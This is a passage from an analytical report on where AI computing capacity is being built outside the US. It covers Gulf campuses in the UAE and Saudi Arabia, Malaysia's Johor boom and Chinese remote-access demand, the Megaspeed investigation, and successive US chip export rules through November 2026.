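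At the rate CoreWeave earned in the second quarter of 2026, a six-month outage would cost a gigawatt AI campus about $4.2 billion in revenue, not counting repairs. Its owner would also keep paying for the chips.

Foreign companies carry much of this risk. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, expects the largest cloud companies to spread their data centers more widely as a hedge. He warned that without long commitments from them, the Gulf's projects could become high-tech real estate without servers. Jacopo Piccelli, who advises data center operators in the region, has seen local investors stay committed while foreign investors split between going ahead and waiting. Khazna, which has a commercial interest in appearing unaffected, says it has noticed no slowdown in customer demand.

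### A dispersed and hardened design

In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one site in Abu Dhabi. Officials were considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. Some facilities could go underground, and those holding military or other sensitive data could go inside mountains in the north and east.

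G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". The two accounts are compatible, because people briefed on the plans expected the first phase to go ahead on its existing site with some added protection, and the redesign would mostly affect the other 4 GW. The industry study in Al Bayan also describes a possible network of sites, though it may draw on the same reporting. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how it would affect costs and opening dates.

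Spreading the chips out would stop a single attack from disabling all of them. It would also give the UAE more places to defend and more substations to build. Burying the servers would protect the most expensive equipment, but chillers have to release their heat outdoors and power lines still have to reach the site.

The protection could easily cost more than the UAE saves developers. In the Carnegie model, before any war, a UAE site was worth about $3.5 billion more per gigawatt than an American one. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost about $14 billion, so a 25% increase in those costs would cancel the advantage, even before the added cost of insurance.

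Spreading the project across several sites may also make it less attractive for training frontier models, since the largest runs are simplest at a single site. OpenAI or another user could still train across sites, but it would be somewhat slower and take more engineering work.

### Power and cooling

Electricity for data centers appears to cost more in Abu Dhabi than in Houston, but less than in most of Europe. The industry study in Al Bayan estimates that data centers pay about 7 cents per kWh in Abu Dhabi and 11 cents in Dubai, while Houston's grid price is 5.5 cents. At those prices, a data center drawing a constant gigawatt would pay about $130 million a year more in Abu Dhabi than in Houston.

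The amount of electricity is a bigger problem than its price. IT Business Net assumes a power usage effectiveness of 1.18, meaning that the whole site draws 1.18 times as much power as its IT equipment. Running flat out, the campus would then use the following:

| IT equipment | Whole site | Electricity per year | Share of UAE demand in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 236 MW | 2.1 TWh | 1.2% |
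| 1,000 MW | 1,180 MW | 10.3 TWh | 6.0% |
| 5,000 MW | 5,900 MW | 51.7 TWh | 29.9% |

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a lower share for the full campus than IT Business Net does, about a quarter of current demand. The two figures would agree if Zanon took 5 GW as the load of the whole site and IT Business Net took it as the load of the equipment alone. The official announcement gives only "5GW of capacity" without specifying which. The two readings differ by 900 MW, almost twice the current total for all data centers in the UAE.

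Forecasts of Emirati power demand leave little room for the campus. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in March 2026 that data centers in the UAE would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's utility has used a similar figure in its planning. The extra 3 TWh would cover the first 200 MW and less than half of a second block. Even at 70% use, the 1 GW cluster alone would need about 7 TWh.

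That forecast doesn't rule out enough power for the campus. According to IT Business Net, it covered ordinary rented data center space, and the state can order new plants for the campus separately. But those plants still have to be built, and Gulf buyers face the same shortage of gas turbines as American buyers.

The UAE plans to run the campus on nuclear, solar and gas power. Solar is cheap there, but electricity demand peaks on August nights, when air conditioners are running and solar panels produce nothing. An AI cluster needs about as much power at night as at noon, so the campus will need batteries, gas plants or a share of the country's nuclear output during those peak hours.

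Cooling in the desert adds little to the cost of a site. A power overhead of 18%, compared with the 14% that Epoch AI assumes for an American site, requires an extra 40 MW per gigawatt of equipment. At Abu Dhabi's prices, that costs about $25 million a year, less than 0.3% of the site's yearly cost. However, the 18% is a design figure, and the overhead will be highest on the same hot nights that strain the grid.

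Saudi Arabia has published less about power for its AI sites. Humain's grid loan should help connect them, and MEED reports that Oxagon has land already zoned for industry and undersea cables to Europe and Africa. The partners there expect to use renewable power, which raises the same question about supply at night.

### Does the Gulf replace Western capacity or add to it?

The American pauses of 2026 didn't cause these projects. Abu Dhabi's campus and Humain's first Nvidia deal date from May 2025, and xAI's agreement from that November, while the pauses in New York and Texas came in July and August 2026. Long waits for grid connections in the United States and Europe began earlier and may have contributed. Both Gulf governments also chose to build because they want industries that can outlast oil.

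Stargate UAE looks mostly like an addition to American capacity rather than a replacement for it. Its partners designed it for the region, and the UAE agreed to pay for American capacity alongside it. OpenAI has also scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites overseas, which suggests that it isn't trying to leave the United States. However, the cluster's 1 GW is twice the operating data center capacity of the whole UAE, and local banks and ministries are unlikely to use all of it. If OpenAI uses the spare chips for training or for requests that it would otherwise have handled in Texas, that part of the cluster replaces American capacity.

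The other 4 GW of the campus is too far from construction to classify. It could host more relocated computing than any other part of the Gulf's plans, because the rules reserve it largely for American cloud companies. If an American company leased capacity there soon after losing a site at home, that would be good evidence of relocation.

If built, the xAI site announced in Saudi Arabia in 2025 would replace data center capacity in the United States. Training Grok does not depend on Saudi demand, and xAI could do it anywhere with enough power. But xAI has so far responded to delays at home by installing its own gas turbines, and the Saudi project has made little visible progress.

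Humain's unnamed American customer is harder to judge. If it wants the 50 MW to train models, it probably could not find power quickly enough elsewhere or got a very good price, but if it is a cloud company that wants to serve Saudi businesses, it is adding capacity. The remaining 34 MW of the Nvidia expansion is mostly an addition, since Humain wants to use it to widen access for businesses and developers.

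Nebius may be replacing European capacity. Its home country has little room on its grid for large new users, and Oxagon's cables lead to Europe. DataVolt also wants foreign customers. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) describes its $1 billion data center at Oxagon as a project for exporting compute. Amazon's and Microsoft's sites in the kingdom are more likely to serve Saudi customers, many of whom want or need to keep their data in the country.

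The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, the American customer's 50 MW and Nebius's 50 MW total 300 MW. Even if all of it replaced Western sites, it would equal only about 1.4% of the 20.9 GW that Knight Frank expects North America to add in 2026 and 2027. Nebius's share won't open before late 2027.

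## Why did Malaysia become a host, and whose computing does it run?

Perhaps half of Malaysia's operating data center capacity serves Chinese companies, many of which came because US export controls stopped them from buying advanced chips at home. There is little sign so far that developers blocked in Virginia or Frankfurt have moved to Malaysia.

### What drew developers to Johor

Johor drew its first operators during Singapore's pause on new data centers, offering land, cheap power, tax allowances and proximity to Singapore. The rating agency Moody's still expects spillover from Singapore to support Malaysia's growth, along with government initiatives and readily available, competitively priced power, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center growth to drive power investment, says Moody's* (2026).

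Malaysia also tries to move quickly. A joint task force of two ministries has coordinated data center policy since February 2025. The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), promised in October to connect approved data centers within one year. The International Energy Agency had earlier put the connection time in Malaysia at just under three years. A developer would gain far more from connecting two years sooner than from saving a few cents on the power price.

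However, the promise covers only approved projects, so some of the waiting may happen before approval. The research firm BMI expects substations and transmission lines to be a worse bottleneck than power plants, and notes that major grid projects take five to ten years (Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply*, 2026). TNB can probably connect a large site within a year only where a nearby substation already has spare capacity.

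Politics also helped Malaysia become a host. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes Southeast Asia as a place where American computing power could meet Chinese demand. Malaysia also requires no license to import AI chips and doesn't make data centers disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

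### 23,500 MW on paper

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters on November 4, 2026 that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The 117 are approved projects, some of them still under construction (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). Only 55 were operating in November (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*).

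Maximum demand is the most power these sites would draw at once if they were all finished, fully equipped and running at full capacity. A utility needs that number to plan substations, but it is a poor measure of how much computing exists.

| Measure | Power |
|---|---|
| Maximum demand of the 117 approved projects | 23,500 MW |
| Electricity demand of all Malaysia, forecast for 2027 | 22,500 MW |
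| Data centers' part of that forecast (11%) | about 2,500 MW |
| Data centers' actual draw in August 2026 | roughly 2,000 MW |
| Operating data center capacity, industry estimate | 1,400 MW |

The two forecast rows use energy ministry figures from The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). The August row is an estimate. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that data centers used a record 9.3% of the country's power in the second week of that month, and 9.3% of the 2027 forecast is about 2,100 MW. This estimate is higher than the industry's 1,400 MW, perhaps because it includes cooling.

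The approved projects would therefore need more electricity than the whole country is likely to use in 2027. Even the government doesn't expect them all to reach full load. It forecasts that data centers will take 21% of 49.8 GW in 2050, or about 10.5 GW, which is less than half of the approved maximum.

Much of the gap exists because construction isn't finished. The 117 projects average 200 MW at full size, while the 55 in operation average about 25 MW, so most of those running must be small or only partly built. Some of the rest may be power that operators reserved without a firm use for it. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project, now in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, because the possible profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. This resembles the speculative queues in Texas and Ohio.

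The investment approved so far could not pay for 23,500 MW either. Malaysia approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). At American prices, the buildings and electrical equipment for 23,500 MW would cost about $330 billion, and adding chips would roughly triple the total. Construction is cheaper in Malaysia, but even at half the American price, the approved investment would cover little more than half of the buildings and electrical equipment.

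BMI's forecast for Johor is more believable. BMI expects the state's new data centers to need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, equivalent to a constant 3.4 GW. That would still be very fast growth, since Johor had about 1.1 GW operating in 2026.

### Where the investment comes from

In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $29 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing, across 86 projects. That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved. In 2021, the sector brought in 1.25 billion ringgit.

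Growth had slowed before Washington announced its new chip rule in November. Approvals totaled 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of the year, or about 48 billion a quarter, then fell to less than 28 billion in the third quarter. One or two large projects could account for the drop, so it isn't strong evidence that the trend has changed.

The investment agency, MIDA, breaks down foreign investment by country only for the whole economy. The table combines Astro Awani's *Malaysia catat RM350.4 bilion pelaburan diluluskan pada sembilan bulan pertama 2026* with MIDA's annual release, Bernama's *Malaysia Breaks Investment Record with RM426.7 Billion in 2025* (2026).

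| Source of investment, all industries | Full year 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.1 billion ringgit | 60.0 billion ringgit |
| China | 58.0 billion ringgit | 38.6 billion ringgit |
| Singapore | 58.3 billion ringgit | 38.5 billion ringgit |

American investment in nine months was four times the total for all of 2025. Data centers probably explain part of that rise, since they make up a large share of approvals, but the figures also include factories. The timing is consistent with American companies looking abroad for power, but equally consistent with companies expanding everywhere at once. Malaysia also approved most of the data center investment before New York and Texas announced their pauses.

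An investor's nationality also doesn't show who uses the computing. MIDA assigned the 2025 investment to the home country of whoever ultimately controls it, so a data center owned by a Singaporean company counts as Singaporean even if a Chinese company rents all of its racks.

### American, Chinese and regional users

About half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates that Teoh reports without naming a source. No public record could confirm this, since data centers don't have to disclose their customers. The estimate is plausible because Nvidia limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. If the partners in Malaysia were close to that limit, the Chinese share of computing there would be near half, though the limit doesn't apply to data centers outside Nvidia's partner program.

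American cloud companies are the other large group, and Oracle, Amazon and Google have invested in the country. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that 36% of the overseas capacity of the largest American cloud companies could move back to the United States, and that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. Those estimates imply that American companies account for about 28% of the pipeline.

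If the operating sites had the same mix, roughly a fifth would be left for everyone else, including customers in Singapore and the rest of the region. The comparison is loose because one estimate covers operating data centers and the other planned ones. Malaysian sites also host social media and e-commerce applications, according to Mustaffa, so some of the capacity runs ordinary cloud services rather than frontier AI.

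### Relocation caused by chip controls

Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced AI chips since 2022. Mustaffa reports that they turned to Southeast Asia, where they could rent time on the same chips in data centers that could legally run them. Under this arrangement, called remote access, the chips stay in Malaysia and the customer uses them over a network from China.

This is relocation in the strict sense, but it was caused by a restriction on chips rather than on land, power or permits. China has cheap electricity and builds quickly. Ending New York's moratorium would give these customers no reason to leave Johor, but many of them might move their computing back to China if the US let them buy the chips.

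At most about 700 MW of Malaysia's operating capacity belongs in this category, and the real figure is probably lower, because a Chinese company that runs a shopping or video app for users in Indonesia would want servers nearby even if it could buy any chip it wanted. Calculating a leakage rate would also require knowing how much compute the controls removed inside China, and Chinese companies may have replaced some of it with domestic chips.

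The Chinese customers complicate the estimate that 30 to 90% of Singapore's lost capacity reappeared in Johor. Export controls explain why a Chinese company rented chips outside China, but it could have rented them in Singapore if Singapore had been approving new data centers. The same capacity in Johor can therefore result from both export controls and Singapore's limits on new data centers, and adding a share for each would count it twice.

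Johor's boom is therefore an unreliable guide to what American moratoriums would do. Johor grew faster because of the chip controls, and an American developer that loses a site in one state faces no similar barrier to building in the next.

### Malaysia's tighter terms

Malaysia has become more selective as its grid fills up. According to BMI, new data centers must now show they have their own power and water supplies before they can connect to the grid. The power requirement is similar to one Ireland adopted in December 2025. The new conditions are awkward for Malaysia because plentiful electricity and water were among its main attractions as a host.

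The strain is greatest in Johor. BMI expects data centers there to use 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity by 2031, up from 6% in 2026, and the extra demand would take more than 90% of the peninsula's net growth in generation. The peninsula has limited access to Sarawak's large hydropower resources, which are on Borneo. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to make up about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*).

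Moody's cites a government projection that data centers will use 31% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity by 2035, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's newer figure of 21% for the whole country by 2050. Moody's estimates that power companies would have to add at least 14 to 17 GW of generating capacity over the next decade, at a cost of 80 to 95 billion ringgit ($20 billion to $23 billion).

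Developers are already looking for their own power supply. Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply* reports that the Singapore-based developer DayOne and TNB's generation arm signed a memorandum in August on supplying up to 1.5 GW to a planned campus in Selangor, possibly with batteries. The same TNB unit is studying an off-grid supply of up to 1.3 GW for an AI park in Pahang, according to The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026). Both plans are still exploratory. Together they would supply enough power for twice the country's operating data center capacity, and neither site is in Johor.

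If these plants burn gas, their developers will have to compete for turbines with buyers in the Gulf and Texas. Malaysia already needs to fill a 9 GW gap in gas-fired capacity by 2032. On-site gas power would therefore reduce Malaysia's speed advantage over an American site that also generates its own power from gas.

The government also plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, which could make data centers pay more of the cost of the power plants they need. How much they will pay depends on rules that have not yet been issued. MIDA has added power and water efficiency standards to one of its digital incentive schemes. A new AI campus can meet these more easily than a requirement to find its own electricity.

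On November 12 Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of advanced chips. Applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many GPUs it will bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The reported list doesn't include customers, so officials could still not know who uses the chips. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country.

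### The Megaspeed case

US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys chips from Nvidia, helped divert advanced chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it takes US export law extremely seriously.

Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented data center space. According to Tan, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor site owned by the conglomerate YTL. This is a different allegation from diverting chips to China. If the chips stayed in Johor, Malaysia hosts computing that a Chinese company uses. If they went to China, Malaysia hosts less computing than its import records suggest.

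Malaysia's position changed within two weeks. On November 12 Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and could not see which law would apply if it had bought the chips for its own use. The next day the ministry denied that it had cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By November 19 Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, although it had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

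On November 24 the US added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian. Mustaffa also lists PT Megaspeed International as Malaysian, but the Malaysian ministry says it is not in Malaysia, and Tan identifies it as Indonesian. MIDA was to advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

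The blacklisting is a problem for landlords as well as Megaspeed. YTL Power, which includes YTL's data center business, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value, in the week of November 10 as investors tried to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented.

### Banks and builders wait for Washington

The US rule announced in November would require licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and to provide large remote computing services to Chinese companies, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). The remote computing requirement threatens existing business in Johor, and the chip requirement could leave new buildings without chips.

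Johari said that operators should comply and that clear rules would help investors. Malaysia also asked Washington to explain how the rule treats services to third parties. Estimates of the damage are more alarming, but the largest come from people the newspapers do not name.

| Estimate | Who made it | Named? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks have paused about half of financing deals for new projects | banking executives | no |
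| Up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" | former project manager in Shanghai | no |
| Projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding | Samuel Tan, Olive Tree Property Consultants | yes |
| A US push to bring data centers home could affect 10% of Malaysia's pipeline | Kenanga Research | yes |

The bankers expected the rule, but Washington had not yet announced it when they spoke. They thought the delays would last up to six months, so the paused deals could still go ahead. One executive at a local investment bank told Teoh that no lender will lend to a company once the US starts investigating it.

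The first two estimates may not be independent. The former manager said operators had reserved half of their future power for Chinese clients, and lenders worried about those clients would pause about the same share of deals. His forecast also assumes that no one else takes the space. Data center companies say demand still exceeds supply, though they have an interest in reassuring their lenders.

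Kenanga's 10% concerns a different threat, a plan President Trump announced in November to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. The proposed measures include a tax, but the details aren't final, and Kenanga doesn't expect much clarity before 2027. It thinks new American investment could slow but that a complete withdrawal is less likely, partly because the United States is short of power itself.

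If Chinese tenants do leave, Johor could have several hundred megawatts of finished buildings with grid connections and no customers. A company that had lost a site in Texas or Frankfurt could then install chips there in months instead of waiting years for power, provided the US granted it a license and Trump's plan did not stop it. That would make Malaysia a better destination for relocated Western computing than it has been so far.

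## What do US export rules let each host buy?

An American company can send advanced AI chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license. In the UAE, it can do this only if it is one of eight companies the US government has named. In Saudi Arabia, every American company needs a license. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats access to these chips as a critical factor for any data center outside the United States.

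### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a finished server can travel from Taiwan to Johor without passing through the United States. US law still applies under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or factory equipment, all of which TSMC uses. BIS's version of the rule for advanced chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world.

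US export rules also apply to a chip after it is sold. They cover exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country, so a Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to sell its servers to another company.

Foreign companies comply mainly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put them on its Entity List, a trade blacklist to which it added Megaspeed in November. Suppliers need a license to send US-controlled goods to a listed company, and a data center that can't buy the next generation of chips soon loses customers. For now, a listing covers only the companies it names. A 2025 rule would extend each listing to the company's majority-owned affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule until January 10, 2027. An unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary can therefore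 still buy some goods that Megaspeed can't.

Hosts could buy Huawei's AI chips instead, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere might violate US export law, because Huawei probably relied on American technology to make them.

### How a license decision works

An exporter starts by checking how powerful the chip is. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A GB300's is about 60,000. The strictest controls begin at 4,800.

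The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer and its ultimate parent, and how the buyer will use the chips. Any one of these can trigger a license requirement.

Exporters apply to BIS for a license online. BIS estimates that the form takes about half an hour, though gathering evidence about the buyer takes far longer. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. An executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide the application or send it to the president, not counting the time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant.

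A license requirement can restrict some hosts much more than others. BIS may review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which usually amounts to a ban. A license can also limit the number of chips, name the permitted users and require security measures.

A developer can apply for an export license during construction, so the wait doesn't necessarily delay a data center. But the developer then has to commit money to the building without knowing whether it can get the chips to fill it. Lenders dislike that uncertainty even when approval is likely.

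The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) also let data centers in certain countries qualify once, in advance, and then receive repeated shipments without a new license for each.

### The 2023 controls

BIS first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The rule applied only to chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections.

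The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test and classified chips by their computing performance. It also set a limit on performance per area of silicon, so manufacturers couldn't avoid the controls by dividing a large chip into several small ones.

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries that BIS places in groups of concern for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) or arms embargoes (D:5). Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in D:4, so both needed licenses. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in none of these groups, and most buyers there could import the same chips freely. The main exception was subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which needed a license wherever they were.

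That difference gave Malaysia an advantage over the Gulf during the years when Johor grew fastest.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which divided countries into tiers and would have put nearly every host under some form of control. The rule required a license for the most advanced chips worldwide, including those covered by the foreign direct product rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

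| Tier | Examples | What buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan | almost unlimited chips |
| Most other countries | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore, India | capped, with larger limits for approved companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | almost nothing |

The general cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100s but only about 13,000 GB300s, which together draw around 26 MW. Orders were exempt from the cap if the buyer took no more than the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year.

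A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for its own allowance, which would have risen to about 5.1 billion TPP (total processing performance) per host country by the end of 2027, enough for 320,000 H100s or about 84,000 GB300s. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE needs roughly 100,000 GB300s, so G42 could not have equipped even that first 200 MW under one allowance.

Companies from the United States and 18 allies had a more generous option, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

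These limits would have restricted relocation fairly tightly. A company with 9 GW in the top tier could have had at most 3 GW in the middle tier, or 25% of its 12 GW total. If a moratorium then removed 3 GW at home, leaving 6 GW in the top tier, the middle-tier limit would have fallen to 2 GW. The company could have moved the lost computing to Canada or Sweden but not to the Gulf or Malaysia.

The diffusion rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

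### Eighteen months without a replacement

After that announcement, BIS kept enforcing license requirements for the three groups of concern. Most buyers in host countries outside those groups, including Malaysia, could again buy without a license.

It was unclear how the rules applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries because the text covering them was in the unenforced rule. BIS settled the question with guidance in May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips exporters had sent to such subsidiaries while the question was open. The guidance did not require data centers to switch off chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips.

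The Gulf states still needed licenses. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department described these requirements only in general terms.

If each GPU counts as one chip, 35,000 GB300s need about 68 MW, roughly a third of the capacity of the first block in Abu Dhabi. Yet the authorization for G42 alone was 2.1 billion TPP (total processing performance), more than two and a half times the general cap the diffusion rule would have set for the whole UAE.

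Humain's allowance is also too small for its plans. Its original 18,000-chip cluster and the 84 MW expansion announced in October 2026 add up to about 45,000 chips, so Humain or its customers would need permission for about 10,000 more. xAI's proposed 500 MW Saudi site would need around 250,000 chips.

In January 2026 BIS also loosened the rules for China, moving applications for chips of the H200 class, a generation behind the GB300, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its maker ships for use in the United States, and production for China can't take factory capacity away from American buyers. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

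The more of these licenses BIS grants, the less a Chinese company needs to rent H200s in Johor, though it still has a reason to rent newer chips there.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 gave the UAE much better terms. It moved the country out of the missile-technology group and into A:5, a group of close US partners. For most countries, that change would remove the chip license requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved entities.

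| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no license |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud subsidiary | no license until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | no license |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm | license required, with favorable review intended |
| All other companies | license or BIS approval required |

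The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or recipients of government grants. In the UAE, where the state owns much of the economy, this means that the national oil company, for example, cannot import chips freely the way a ministry can.

The eight American companies' approval also covers their subsidiaries. Anthropic and CoreWeave are not on the list, so to use chips in the UAE, each would need a license or BIS approval to receive them, or would have to rent capacity from a company that already has them. The rule therefore favors the largest developers over smaller ones that might need power more urgently.

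#### Everyone who uses the chips must qualify

A shipment is license-free only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and all end users are approved. Purchasers and intermediaries don't need approval. Stargate UAE fits these terms well because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all approved.

It is less clear whether a company that only rents time on the chips counts as an end user. If it does, a cloud provider in Abu Dhabi that had imported chips without a license could rent time on them only to other approved entities. If it doesn't, the list limits who may hold the chips but has much less effect on who may use them.

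Approval also doesn't override BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users. Since November 2026 those restrictions have also limited remote access by Chinese companies, so even G42 or Microsoft may need a license if it plans to rent a large amount of computing in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese customer.

#### How other companies can join the list

An applicant asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must notify the applicant within another five days. The rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no role in this decision, although both normally review export licenses.

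Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to build a data center, so for an American company considering Abu Dhabi, the list is more a political obstacle than a source of delay. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

#### April 6, 2027

G42 and Core42 have license-free access for just under nine months. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply through the ordinary approval process to keep their status.

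The rule doesn't define what becoming a US company involves. A new headquarters might be enough, or BIS might expect American ownership, which would be a much larger change for a company controlled by the UAE president's brother.

The deadline matters because almost all of the Abu Dhabi campus would need its chips after April, even on G42's own schedule. OpenAI, Oracle and the other American companies would keep their approval, so the partners could still ship chips to an American operator in G42's buildings, as long as they made sure that G42 was neither the final recipient nor an end user. The expiry therefore gives Washington more influence over who controls the campus than over whether it opens.

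#### "Without compromising" the American buildout

BIS says it aims to give approved entities access to chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but the amendments contain nothing to enforce this. They don't cap the number of chips, give American buyers priority or mention the UAE's promise to invest in matching American data centers. The January 2026 rule for China, by contrast, made American supply a condition of every license.

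Washington could still enforce the promise by refusing to renew G42's approval or revising the list. For now, if chips are scarce, the UAE rule doesn't prevent Microsoft from sending a rack to Abu Dhabi that it could have installed in Texas.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. It formally repeals the diffusion rule and adds restrictions on five host countries and on computing that foreign data centers rent to Chinese companies. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

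#### Five countries that now need licenses

Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries to this list. BIS also threatens consequences, such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls, for countries that tolerate evasion.

The five-country requirement exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. If CoreWeave lost a site in Texas, it could send the chips to Johor without a license but not to Abu Dhabi. A German cloud company that lost a site in Frankfurt would need a license in both places, and so would a Malaysian or Singaporean company buying chips for its own data center.

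An American company should keep its license exemption when it leases from a local landlord, as long as the chips are going to that company. Johor's developers therefore have a strong incentive to replace Chinese tenants with American ones. President Trump's plan to restrict American companies from building overseas would weaken that incentive, because it targets the same companies that the license rule exempts.

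#### Limits on remote access

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule partly keeps that position and regulates the chips instead. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will review applications case by case.

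"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, drawing around 1 MW, or 200 GB300s, which fit in three racks. The threshold is low enough to cover almost any serious AI business with Chinese customers. It is also less than half of what one buyer could have imported each year under the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders.

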